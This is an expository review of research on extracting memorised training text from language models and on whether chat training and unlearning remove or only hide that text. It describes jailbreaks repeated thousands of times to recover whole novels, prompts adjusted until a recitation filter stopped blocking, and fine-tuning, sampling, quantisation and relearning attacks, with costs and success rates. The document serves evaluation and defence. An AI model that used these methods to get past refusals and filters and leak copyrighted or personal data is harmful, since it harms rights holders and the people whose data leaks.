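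A defence has removed a text if the model no longer gives it unusually high probability after any prompt. It has merely hidden the text if that probability is low in ordinary conversations but still high in some other setting. A user can then extract the text by finding such a setting or training the model further.

An evaluator can extract a text to prove that it is hidden in a model's weights, but a failed attempt does not prove that the text is gone. Fine-tuning is useful for extraction. If a model starts reciting a novel after a short round of training on unrelated text, the novel must already have been in the weights, because it was not in the new training data. The same reasoning applies to models that have been through unlearning.

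### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr and colleagues first published their work on ChatGPT in November 2023 and expanded it in the 2025 paper. They began by using an existing attack, prompting gpt-3.5-turbo with short random snippets of Wikipedia, and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens belonged to 50-token strings copied from the web. They then tried gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a similar model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. Its rate was 0.85%, roughly 40 times as high.

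The chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, might have memorised less than the open models in the same study, or its training might have hidden what it had memorised. Larger models generally memorise more, so if it had memorised less, it would probably have been much smaller than the open models. Nasr and colleagues thought such a small size very unlikely for a model that performed so well.

The researchers designed two attacks to test the second explanation. The "divergence" attack, which pushes the model out of its chat style, produced the 150-fold increase, to nearly 3% of tokens. The second attack used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to undo the chat behaviour and raised the share to 16.9%, an increase of more than 900-fold.

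OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers checked the output for text copied from public training datasets. They merged four of the largest into a 9-terabyte collection and built an index to search it quickly for any string. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, and for the fine-tuning attack they excluded anything that appeared in the fine-tuning data.

A coincidental match of 50 tokens is so unlikely that the model must have learned the text from some copy, though OpenAI may not have trained on that particular web page. The method misses all near-verbatim copies and any text that was not in the 9 terabytes, such as licensed or private data, so the true rates were probably higher.

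The 900-fold figure depends on a starting rate close to zero, which is hard to measure precisely. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, the same chat model started at a rate of 0.08%, and fine-tuning raised it about 210-fold. The absolute rates are more informative. This table gives the share of output tokens that belonged to copied strings in the smaller test. It includes two versions of the fine-tuning attack, which used different training texts.

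| Chat model | Before the attack | Weaker version | Stronger version | Related model without chat training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% | 2.48% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% | not tested |
| Llama 2 Chat (70 billion parameters) | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% | 4.11% |

Under the stronger attack, GPT-3.5 produced far more copied text than the related model without chat training, so the attack must have done more than undo the chat training. It probably also made the model more likely to recite. These percentages measure how readily a model copies after an attack, not how much of its training data it has memorised.

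Llama 2's chat version copied nothing in this test, and fine-tuning brought the rate back to only about a third of the original model's. Chat training may have removed some of the text, or the attack may have failed to reach it. Nasr and colleagues suspect that more memorised data remains. They had direct evidence that their attack on GPT-3.5 missed some memorised text. When they gave the fine-tuned model the openings of passages they had already extracted from it, it correctly completed the next 50 tokens for just over 75% of the passages.

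**Cost and scale.** The divergence attack recovered 27,171 distinct passages with $200 of queries. The model produced more than 93% of them only once, which suggests that further queries would have recovered many more. Automated tools found phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of the outputs they scanned. Fine-tuning cost less, at $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

The divergence attack worked poorly on other models. It failed on GPT-4. It made Gemini 1.5 Pro abandon its task in 44% of 3,750 outputs but recovered text from only 23 training documents, at a total cost of $113. An evaluator who tried only this attack on GPT-4 would have found almost no leakage, even though more than a tenth of the model's output was copied text under the fine-tuning attack.

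Nasr and colleagues discovered the ChatGPT flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. A patch now blocks their divergence attack, but it left the memorised data in the model. In the terms Uesato and colleagues used for image classifiers, the patch increased obscurity to one attack without reducing the leakage. Nasr and colleagues expected the fine-tuning attack to be harder to stop without major changes to the fine-tuning service.

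### Four commercial models and one novel

Most of the passages from ChatGPT were short. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more until it refused, it reached the end or the budget ran out.

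Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to act against its refusal training. They repeated it up to 10,000 times per book, stopping at the first success.

They measured copying by finding runs of words that appeared in the same order in the output and the book. They joined runs separated by only a few words, then discarded any run with fewer than 100 matching words. This undercounts the copying but makes chance matches very unlikely. The table shows one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the requests for more text, not the jailbreak attempts.

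| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Requests for more text | Cost | Longest passage, in words | Share of book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 821 | 4.0% |

The last column is misleading on its own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaked the most text but refused at first, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced three-quarters of the book for less than three dollars without a jailbreak.

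The results also depend on how many attempts the evaluator allows. With a limit of 100 jailbreak attempts, both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 would have scored 0%. With a limit of 1,000, Claude would have scored 95.8% and GPT-4.1 still 0%. A report that a model "did not reproduce the book" therefore means little without the number of attempts.

A single count of attempts is a rough measure. If the attempts are independent, a first success on attempt 258 is consistent with a success rate from about 0.01% to 1.4% per attempt. For a first success on attempt 5,179, the range is about 0.0005% to 0.07%. These ranges overlap, so the results for this one book are not enough to conclude that GPT-4.1 was harder to jailbreak. The evidence comes from the other books, where GPT-4.1 almost always took many more attempts, often 10 to 1,000 times as many. An evaluator should repeat the whole procedure several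 times and report the spread.

Even GPT-4.1's 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but it may have memorised more. The researchers recovered more text with a more intensive procedure that started from the opening sentence of each chapter. That procedure assumes the attacker already has those sentences, so the two results belong to different threat models.

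Ahmed and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the models. They adjusted the settings separately for each model, and those settings greatly affected how much text Gemini 2.5 Pro produced. They also chose books that an open model was known to have memorised heavily. Even so, most combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none could continue its opening.

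Google's recitation filter stopped some early runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers changed their procedure until the filter no longer stopped the runs, so their work is the closest thing to a published adaptive test of that filter.

The researchers told all four developers about the problem on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. No one appears to have published the same tests on later models, so it is unclear whether newer refusal training resists extraction better.

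### Fine-tuning and 81 books

Ahmed and colleagues attacked the chat models without modifying them. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages of prose, a task that a company might use for a writing assistant. They then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. For each excerpt of a few hundred words, they gave the model a detailed summary and collected 100 attempts at writing the passage.

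The main measure, "book memorization coverage", is the share of a book's words that fall within a match of at least five consecutive words in any output. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36%, and it never copied more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, coverage reached 85–90% for the most heavily copied books, and the longest unbroken copies were over 460 words.

In one set of tests, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on an author's books, holding one out for testing, and average coverage was 35%. In another, they fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested on 51 books by 32 other authors, and average coverage was 49%. The two sets contained different books, so the higher figure does not mean that training on Murakami is more effective. But the Murakami result shows that a model can start reproducing an author's work without learning that author's style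 during fine-tuning.

**Public-domain and synthetic training text.** The researchers next tested whether fine-tuning on any stories would have this effect. They trained models on public-domain novels by Virginia Woolf and, separately, on machine-generated stories, then tested each version on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Woolf worked about as well as training on Murakami. The synthetic stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long copies.

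Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings back memorised text when the new training data resembles or repeats the model's original training data. Woolf's novels are widely available online and were almost certainly in the original data. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison used only one test book, and the synthetic stories differed from Woolf's novels in style as well as in familiarity. Fine-tuning on literary fiction written after the models' original training would separate the effects of style and familiarity. In either case, a fine-tuning service cannot prevent extraction by checking customers' data for copyrighted books, because fine-tuning on public-domain novels also brings back memorised text.

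The best evidence that chat training hides text comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because its developer, Meta, released versions from before and after chat training. Before chat training, coverage reached 92.0%, and copied passages ran to as many as 2,680 words. After chat training, coverage of the test books was between 10.5% and 24.5%. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version on Murakami's writing, coverage rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Coverage of two French novels in the test followed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning data was in English.

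The ChatGPT comparison involved two models that might have differed in other ways. Here the only differences were the later rounds of training, and the final round did not include the books that reappeared. Most of the text was therefore already in the weights before that round. Coverage did not return to its original level, so chat training may have weakened memorization of some passages, or the fine-tuning may not have been enough to bring them all back.

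### The dispute over five-word matches

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls the measurement behind Liu and colleagues' coverage figures invalid. Cooper, who worked on the ChatGPT study and the study of four commercial models, decided to publish the objections after plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases asked about using the figures as evidence.

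The main objection is that five words are too few, since the usual threshold is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear in any competent piece of fiction. The procedure also creates many opportunities for chance matches. A book with 300 excerpts produces 30,000 outputs, which total roughly 100 times the length of the book, and the software compares each output with the whole book. If a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, all six places count as covered.

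Cooper is also concerned that the summaries may leak the text. GPT-4o wrote them from the book, at about half the length of each excerpt and in the original order of events. The researchers removed any five-word sequence that also appeared in the prompt, but a summary can still supply names, objects and shorter phrases that make a match more likely.

Cooper also criticised the paper for lacking negative controls. The current version has two controls for chance overlap. In the first, Liu and colleagues compared each of 30 books with three unrelated books and found average coverage of 0.9%. In the second, they compared each book with outputs that fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books, and coverage averaged 11.1%.

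The second control is more relevant because it includes the effect of collecting so many outputs. GPT-4o's 7.36% before fine-tuning is below the chance level in that control, so it is not evidence that the model was leaking anything. The averages of 35% and 49% after fine-tuning are well above that level.

However, the control probably underestimates how much matching would occur without memorisation. A model given a summary of *Coraline* will use the book's names and describe its scenes, so it should produce more of the book's phrases than a model writing about something else. Running the full procedure on a book the models were never trained on would give a better estimate.

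**The long copies.** Longer matches avoid most of these problems, and Cooper accepts the long ones as genuine extraction. Liu and colleagues report how much of the coverage came from matches of different lengths:

| Length of match | Share of coverage, same author | Share of coverage, other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
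| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

Liu and colleagues cite matches of 50 words or more as evidence that the coverage does not come from short, generic phrases. For the average book, the table supports Cooper. In the tests on other authors, coverage was 49%, and matches of at least 50 words made up 5.6% of that, or a little under 3% of the book. With the usual threshold of about 37 words, the figure would be between 3% and 6%. In the same-author tests, it would be about 1%.

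The figures for some books were far above the averages. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in matches of at least 50 words, and 44% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Leakage from the summaries is unlikely to explain copies this long. Across more than 73,000 combinations of excerpt and model, the similarity between a summary and its excerpt had almost no correlation with the length of the longest copy. That analysis does not rule out leakage behind the five-word matches, because it considered only the longest match in each case. But the models also recited passages from parts of the book that the summary had not described. These made up about 40% of GPT-4o's copies longer than 20 words.

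The evidence shows that fine-tuning can make chat models produce long passages that they would not otherwise produce, and that for a few very popular books these passages make up much of the text. It does not show that the models can reproduce most of a typical book, despite what the headline figures suggest.

Liu and colleagues describe their prompts as containing no text from the books, but they needed the books to write the summaries. This threat model suits a publisher trying to prove that a model has memorised its novels. Someone hoping to read a novel for free would have to find equally detailed summaries elsewhere, then work out which parts of 100 different outputs were genuine. Cooper adds that the paper does not report the cost of the experiments, which a court would need to know to judge how easily a user could do the same.

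### What chat training does achieve

Chat training greatly reduces accidental copying. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o detailed plot summaries and instructions to imitate the author, which is closer to ordinary use than prompting with 50 tokens of a training text. Across 81 books, it never copied more than 26 consecutive words. The much lower rates in the chat versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also support this, although those tests used random snippets of text and did not resemble real conversations.

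Ordinary fine-tuning may remove this benefit. A company could fine-tune a chat model to write in a particular style, without trying to extract anything, and end up with a model that recites passages from novels. Liu and colleagues point out that customers could then publish copied text without realising it. Testing the original chat model would not reveal this problem, so developers who offer fine-tuning should also test fine-tuned models.

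Chat training mainly increases the effort a deliberate attacker needs. Ahmed and colleagues needed thousands of attempts to get past GPT-4.1's refusals, and further refusals then cut the extraction short, which is an improvement on a model that complies at once. The attempts cost little money, but a provider might detect thousands of similar requests from one account, so refusals could offer more protection than the low cost suggests.

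How much the extra cost matters depends on the text. Few people would spend $120 and make hundreds of requests for an imperfect copy of a novel they could buy for much less. Someone who wants a medical record or an unpublished document has no cheap way to buy it and may pay far more. Refusals and request limits do little to stop someone who has the model's weights.

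## Unlearning and other changes to a trained model

Chat training leaves much of the memorised text in a model's weights. Unlearning aims to remove it. The developer changes the weights of a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a chosen set of texts, called the "forget set". This might follow a copyright complaint or a request under European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased.

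The reliable way to remove a text from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model, but this is rarely affordable. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. A cheaper exact method splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one of them. This is still very expensive for large language models, so developers mostly use approximate methods. These methods come with no guarantee, and tests are the only evidence that they work.

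### How the main methods work

Most approximate methods are a short round of fine-tuning with two goals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the quantity to minimise as:

forget loss (on the texts to remove) + α × retain loss (on texts to keep)

The number α sets how much the developer cares about preserving the model's other abilities. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

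**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by making each token of a text less probable instead of more. It has no built-in stopping point, so without a retain loss it can ruin the model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model's score on questions about material it was supposed to keep fell from 55 to zero.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** adapts a technique for training models on human preferences. It treats each forget text as a bad answer and penalises the model according to how probable the text is now (P) compared with before unlearning (P₀):

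NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

The developer chooses β. Once P is far below P₀, the loss is almost flat and changes the model less. NPO therefore usually does less damage than gradient ascent.

**Representation misdirection (RMU)** changes the model's weights around one chosen layer. Texts the model should forget then produce something like random noise at that layer, which the later layers cannot use.

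**Weight editing** involves trying to find where the model stores a text or fact and changing the weights there. ROME and MEMIT, two widely used methods, calculate a change to specific weight matrices. Other methods search for the weights that matter most to a memorised passage and set them to zero. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) found that removing individual weights reduced memorisation better than removing whole neurons.

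### The retrained model as the standard

Ideally, unlearning produces a model that nobody could tell apart from the retrained model, which is trained in the same way but without the forget set. Two training runs on the same data give slightly different models, so the strict comparison is between the range of models that unlearning produces and the range that retraining produces.

The retrained model still scores above zero on tests of forgetting. Zhang and colleagues gave models the beginning of each BBC news article in MUSE, a common benchmark, and scored the overlap between the continuation and the original from 0 to 100. The original model scored 58.4. The retrained model scored 20.8, because some news prose is easy to predict. Gradient ascent scored 0.0, which is further from the ideal of 20.8 than a score of 20 would be, though it looks like perfect forgetting.

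Retraining is practical only when the forget set entered the model through a small round of fine-tuning, as in MUSE and TOFU. TOFU uses question-and-answer pairs on 200 invented authors. A third benchmark, WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge that models pick up throughout their original training, so it has no retrained model to compare against.

### Rephrased questions and internal states

Patil, Hase and Bansal tested whether weight editing removes a single fact in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023). They took 587 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could already state, and used ROME to delete them one at a time. By the usual measure, the edits worked almost perfectly. They then allowed the attacker 20 candidate answers per fact and counted an attack as successful if the right answer was among them.

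Two of the attacks read the model's internal states. A language model builds up its prediction layer by layer, and a technique called the logit lens converts the state after any layer into probabilities for the next token. A deleted answer was often among the most probable tokens in the middle layers but no longer among them by the last layer. The first attack collected the most probable tokens from several layers, and the second collected those whose probability changed most between layers. A third attack rephrased the question and needed no access to the weights.

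Patil and colleagues also trained edits to resist particular attacks. The table shows how often each attack recovered the fact.

| Aim of the edit | Top tokens in middle layers | Largest changes between layers | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an empty answer | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Keep the answer out of the top tokens in middle layers | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Make middle layers as uncertain as possible | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
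| Give no answer to rephrased questions either | 56.4% | 60.7% | 29.3% |

The defence in the second row, which was tuned on one attack, cut that attack's success by almost 90% but a closely related attack's by less than half. The last defence failed against the attack it was built for because it worked only on the exact rephrasings used in training. The answers were single words, and 20 guesses will sometimes include the right word by luck, so even a model that never knew the facts would have scored above zero.

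Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, examined "Who's Harry Potter", a well-known model whose developers had fine-tuned Llama 2 on text in which generic words replaced names and terms from the books. On the developers' own measure, in which GPT-4 rated how much familiarity with the series the model's continuations showed, the model scored 77% below the original.

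That advantage largely held when Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, and jailbreaks raised the score only modestly. But the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short trivia questions. Its developers had trained it to avoid Harry Potter terms when continuing a story, and their measure checked whether it did. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's internal states also picked out the right answers to easy questions as accurately as those trained on the original's.

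Evaluators interested in extraction need to test whether a model copies passages, rather than whether it recalls facts. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) provides such a test. After unlearning by gradient ascent, models given the original prompt reproduced an average of 19 tokens of the memorised text. Starting the prompt at a different point in the passage raised the average to 35, and rewording the prompt raised it to 31. The unlearning had mainly suppressed copying from the original prompt, which is the one the standard test uses.

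In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), MEMIT reduced a small model's recall of memorised sequences by four orders of magnitude, but a classifier applied to the model's internal states detected memorisation as well as before. Some trace of the sequences therefore remains in the model, though a trace that is enough to detect memorisation may not be enough to reconstruct the text.

### Lower numerical precision

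Zhang and colleagues found that quantisation can undo unlearning without any attacker. Companies often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer digits, to save memory. If the largest weight in a block is 200, a 4-bit format can store only multiples of 25. A weight of 30 is stored as 25, and if unlearning has changed it to 33, it is still stored as 25. An 8-bit format stores multiples of about 1.6, so the change survives.

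Unlearning usually changes a model's weights very little, because large changes damage the model. Rounding the weights can therefore bring back something close to the original model. This table gives the scores for copied text on the two parts of MUSE, news articles and Harry Potter novels. Of the two retain losses, one continues training on the texts to keep, and the other holds the model's predictions on those texts close to the original model's.

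| Model | News, full precision | News, 4-bit | Novels, full precision | Novels, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, matched predictions | 14.1 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, continued training | 0.3 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| NPO, matched predictions | 16.6 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 70.9 |

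The paper's main result is that, at full precision, these methods left 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove, compared with 83% at 4 bits. This somewhat overstates the problem. For example, the paper gets a rise from 13% to 89% for the novels by dividing the unlearned model's score by the original model's score at the same precision. By that calculation, the 4-bit retrained model would "retain" 16% of the novels and 54% of the news, although it had never trained on either.

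A fairer measure is how far each 4-bit model's score has moved from the retrained model's score back towards the original's. For the novels, it moved 73% of the way for NPO with continued training and 86% for gradient ascent with matched predictions, but only 6% for gradient ascent with continued training. Most of the text came back in three of the four cases. At 8 bits, the scores barely changed.

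Larger weight changes help unlearning survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on only the most relevant parts of the network, and a model unlearned using NPO with continued training then copied nothing from the novels, even at 4 bits. With gradient ascent, however, the same approach reduced the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35 to almost zero. Two other methods also appear to resist rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports 4-bit copying scores of 5.8 for the news and 0.9 for the novels, and *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits.

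Quantisation is the easiest of these failures to prevent. A provider that controls its own model can test the exact version it plans to release. If it publishes the weights, it should test the common 4-bit formats too, since many users will convert the model themselves.

### Sampling many answers

Standard unlearning benchmarks mostly use greedy decoding, so they check only one answer per question. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) instead sampled up to 1,024 answers per question. Under greedy decoding, "Who's Harry Potter" appeared to leak nothing on their questions. With sampling, the upper confidence limit on the leakage rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. This limit is not a measured rate, but some of the sampled answers were correct. Pairs of methods with identical greedy scores also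 behaved very differently under sampling.

To fix this, they added a term to NPO that makes the model more certain of its answers to questions about the forget set, so that it gives nearly the same harmless reply every time. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) later tested this method differently, by measuring whether at least one of k sampled answers contains the correct information. The table gives their results on TOFU with unrestricted sampling, where a score of 1 means that the correct information leaked for every question.

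| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| NPO with the certainty term | 0.246 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE, the paper's own method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The certainty term made NPO slightly worse here. The second row matters more, because the retrained model never saw these authors and still gave at least one correct answer to 62% of the questions. Someone asked for an invented author's field of study will probably guess it within 128 tries. One of the paper's examples uses a news story about a Polish bus to the town of Hel whose number changed from 666. The retrained model had never trained on the story, but one of its 64 answers gave the correct new number, 669.

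Only the excess over the retrained model is evidence of incomplete unlearning. For NPO, that excess is 12 percentage points, which is a real failure but a much smaller one than one would infer from 0.745. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retrained model. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to forget, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from this benchmark.

RULE repeatedly samples answers to the questions in the forget set and trains the model against the ones that leak. Its score therefore partly reflects resistance to the attack it was tuned to, and it still needs testing against rephrased questions and retraining. Its score of 0.041 is also far below the retrained model's, so the model may avoid correct answers in a way that an ordinary model would not.

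Sampling settings also affect the result. When the researchers sampled only from the few most probable tokens at each step, leakage on TOFU hardly rose as the number of sampled answers increased from 1 to 128. An evaluator should use the settings an attacker could choose, not the product's defaults.

### Attacks fitted to each text

A model that avoids a text too strongly can reveal that the text was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues studied this with a version of LiRA, the membership inference attack that Aerni and colleagues ran against image classifiers. In the version used by Hayes and colleagues, the comparison models had either unlearned a record or never trained on it. The attack judges each record separately, whereas earlier evaluations of unlearning mostly used one rule for all records.

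The CIFAR-10 test used 10,240 unlearned classifiers, each of which had to forget 200 images. Without unlearning, the attack was right over 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best earlier attack was less than 55% accurate against the two strongest unlearning methods. The fitted attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so these methods gave real protection, but less than the earlier results implied. The methods ranked in a similar order under both attacks, which suggests that an attack that needs little compute may be enough for choosing between methods during development.

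The results for language were worse. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on about 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones, including false statements and private details such as salaries. After confirming that the model had memorised all 300, they tried to make it unlearn them, using either gradient ascent or further training on the other data. The fitted attack stayed above 80% accuracy for everything except strings of random characters. In one run, these strings were best protected after two passes of unlearning, but by the tenth pass they were as exposed as at the start, because the model then assigned them such low probability that they stood out.

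It is difficult to know when to stop unlearning, because different texts need different amounts and any one stopping point will be too early for some and too late for others. The researchers tried to stop unlearning each string once it looked like text the model had never seen, but the attack still reached over 75%, because unlearning the remaining strings kept affecting the ones they had dropped.

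Unlearning can also expose people whose data was not removed. With one method, the attack became more successful on nearly 70% of the images the classifier was meant to keep. Many methods continue to train the model on the retained data, which can make it memorise that data more strongly. A company that honours one customer's deletion request could therefore make other customers' records easier to identify.

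*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes between whether an attacker can detect that a record was once in the training data and whether the record's content is gone from the model.

### Retraining on related or harmless text

Relearning has done more than any other attack to change opinion about unlearning. The attacker briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and checks whether the forgotten material returns. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) deliberately used fine-tuning text that did not contain the answers.

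To test copying, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel until it had memorised the text, then made it unlearn the excerpt. They then retrained it on general facts about three of the characters, written by GPT-4, with no text from the excerpt. Given the first half of each of 15 80-word passages, the retrained model produced much closer copies of the second half than it had after unlearning, some of them word for word. On WMDP, an automated judge rated answers from 1 to 10. The average was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and retraining on general public information raised it to 6.2, close to the original model's score.

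A smaller experiment suggests how this works. The researchers trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" repeatedly appeared together, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times per list in the original data, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but left the link between them, and a stronger link was easier to revive.

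The more thoroughly a model had unlearned a text, the harder it was for the attack to recover the text. Against RMU, the attack easily restored the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions but not its ability to complete sentences, which is what matters for extraction.

Hu and colleagues found that retraining worked best with text on related topics, but the later *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar form matters more. In its experiments, text in the same format about different people restored the forgotten answers, while text about the same people in a different format did not. An evaluator should try both kinds of text, since a test with only topical text could miss the leak.

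### Was the text stored or taught again?

If an unlearned model can answer questions about a novel after an attacker retrains it on three chapters, the answers may already have been in its weights, or it may have just learned them from the chapters. Lynch and colleagues' retraining test has this ambiguity. They fine-tuned "Who's Harry Potter" on up to 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about 10% of the series, and it came close to the original model's familiarity score. Hu and colleagues point out that such excerpts directly answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are.

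The control that separates the two explanations is to give the same retraining to a model that never saw the forgotten text. The evaluator uses the same data, order, learning rate and number of steps for both models:

recovery from storage = score of the unlearned model after retraining − score of the never-exposed model after the same retraining

For example, suppose both models answer 20% of the questions at first. After retraining, the unlearned model answers 65% and the never-exposed model 35%. The retraining text accounts for about 15 points of the unlearned model's 45-point gain, and the other 30 came from something that unlearning had left behind. Lynch and colleagues also retrained a second model, but they used the original Llama 2, which could already answer questions about the books. Their comparison shows whether the unlearned model catches up with the original, but it can't separate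 what the retraining text added from what unlearning left behind.

A large positive difference is strong evidence that the material was still stored, but a difference of zero is much weaker evidence that it was gone. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained small networks on artificial rules, suppressed some of them by fine-tuning, and then taught them again. The networks relearned the simplest rules more slowly than a network starting from random weights, because they first had to undo the suppression. Relearning also began to slow while a classifier could still read the rules almost perfectly from the network's internal states.

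A damaged model can also look resistant to relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little, while the version made with RMU, which left the rest of the model mostly intact, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. A simple check would be to teach each model some unrelated new facts. If a model can't learn those either, its failure to relearn the forgotten ones isn't evidence of resistance.

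For a large commercial model, there is usually no version trained without the data in question. The evaluator can instead plant canaries in a fine-tuning dataset and train a second copy of the model without them, or test long passages that the retraining text could not have taught, as in the tests of fine-tuned chat models on novels.

### Methods and benchmarks in 2026

Current benchmarks are considerably harder than those of 2023 and 2024. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) introduced SUITE, a test set with a wider range of questions, and every method it compared appeared to forget less than under an earlier protocol. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds questions on topics close to the forgotten one, to catch methods that remove too much, and reports the highest accuracy achieved by any of several jailbreaks. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*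 (2026) notes that privacy rankings change with the data, the model and the attack, which makes scores from different benchmarks hard to combine.

A top score on a fixed test is a poor predictor of how well a method resists relearning. In *BLADE* (2026), an automated judge gave the paper's own method a leakage score of 0.01 on one TOFU test, against 0.6 to 1.8 for seven other methods. The method did worse after the researchers retrained the model once on the forget set. The retraining text contained the answers, so without a control the decline does not show how much the model had still stored before retraining.

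RMU and similar methods have held up poorly against attackers who have the model's weights. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning the model, pruning it, or removing a single direction from its internal activity often restored accuracy to near the original level. Searching for adversarial prompts worked less well, which the researchers attribute to uninformative gradients. The same effect misled evaluators of image classifiers in 2018. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), an earlier attack of this kind brought accuracy on WMDP's biology questions back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

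The most resistant family of unlearning methods depends on the attack. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods such as NPO, which push the model's outputs away from the forget set, generally held up better when the attacker retrained the model on the forgotten topic. Methods that disrupt the model's internal activity were more resistant to fine-tuning on unrelated material.

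Some recent methods resist relearning better. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes one, FRP, and tests it on TOFU, with a retrained model as the reference for each forget set. When the attacker retrained on a mixture of forgotten and retained data, FRP leaked the least of all the unlearning methods in every comparison, and it also leaked the least under all eight variations of the attack that had any effect. Its advantage was less consistent under weaker attacks. The study found that a model could seem robust when the attacker had only retained data, but return most of the forgotten content once the attacker also had some of the forget set.

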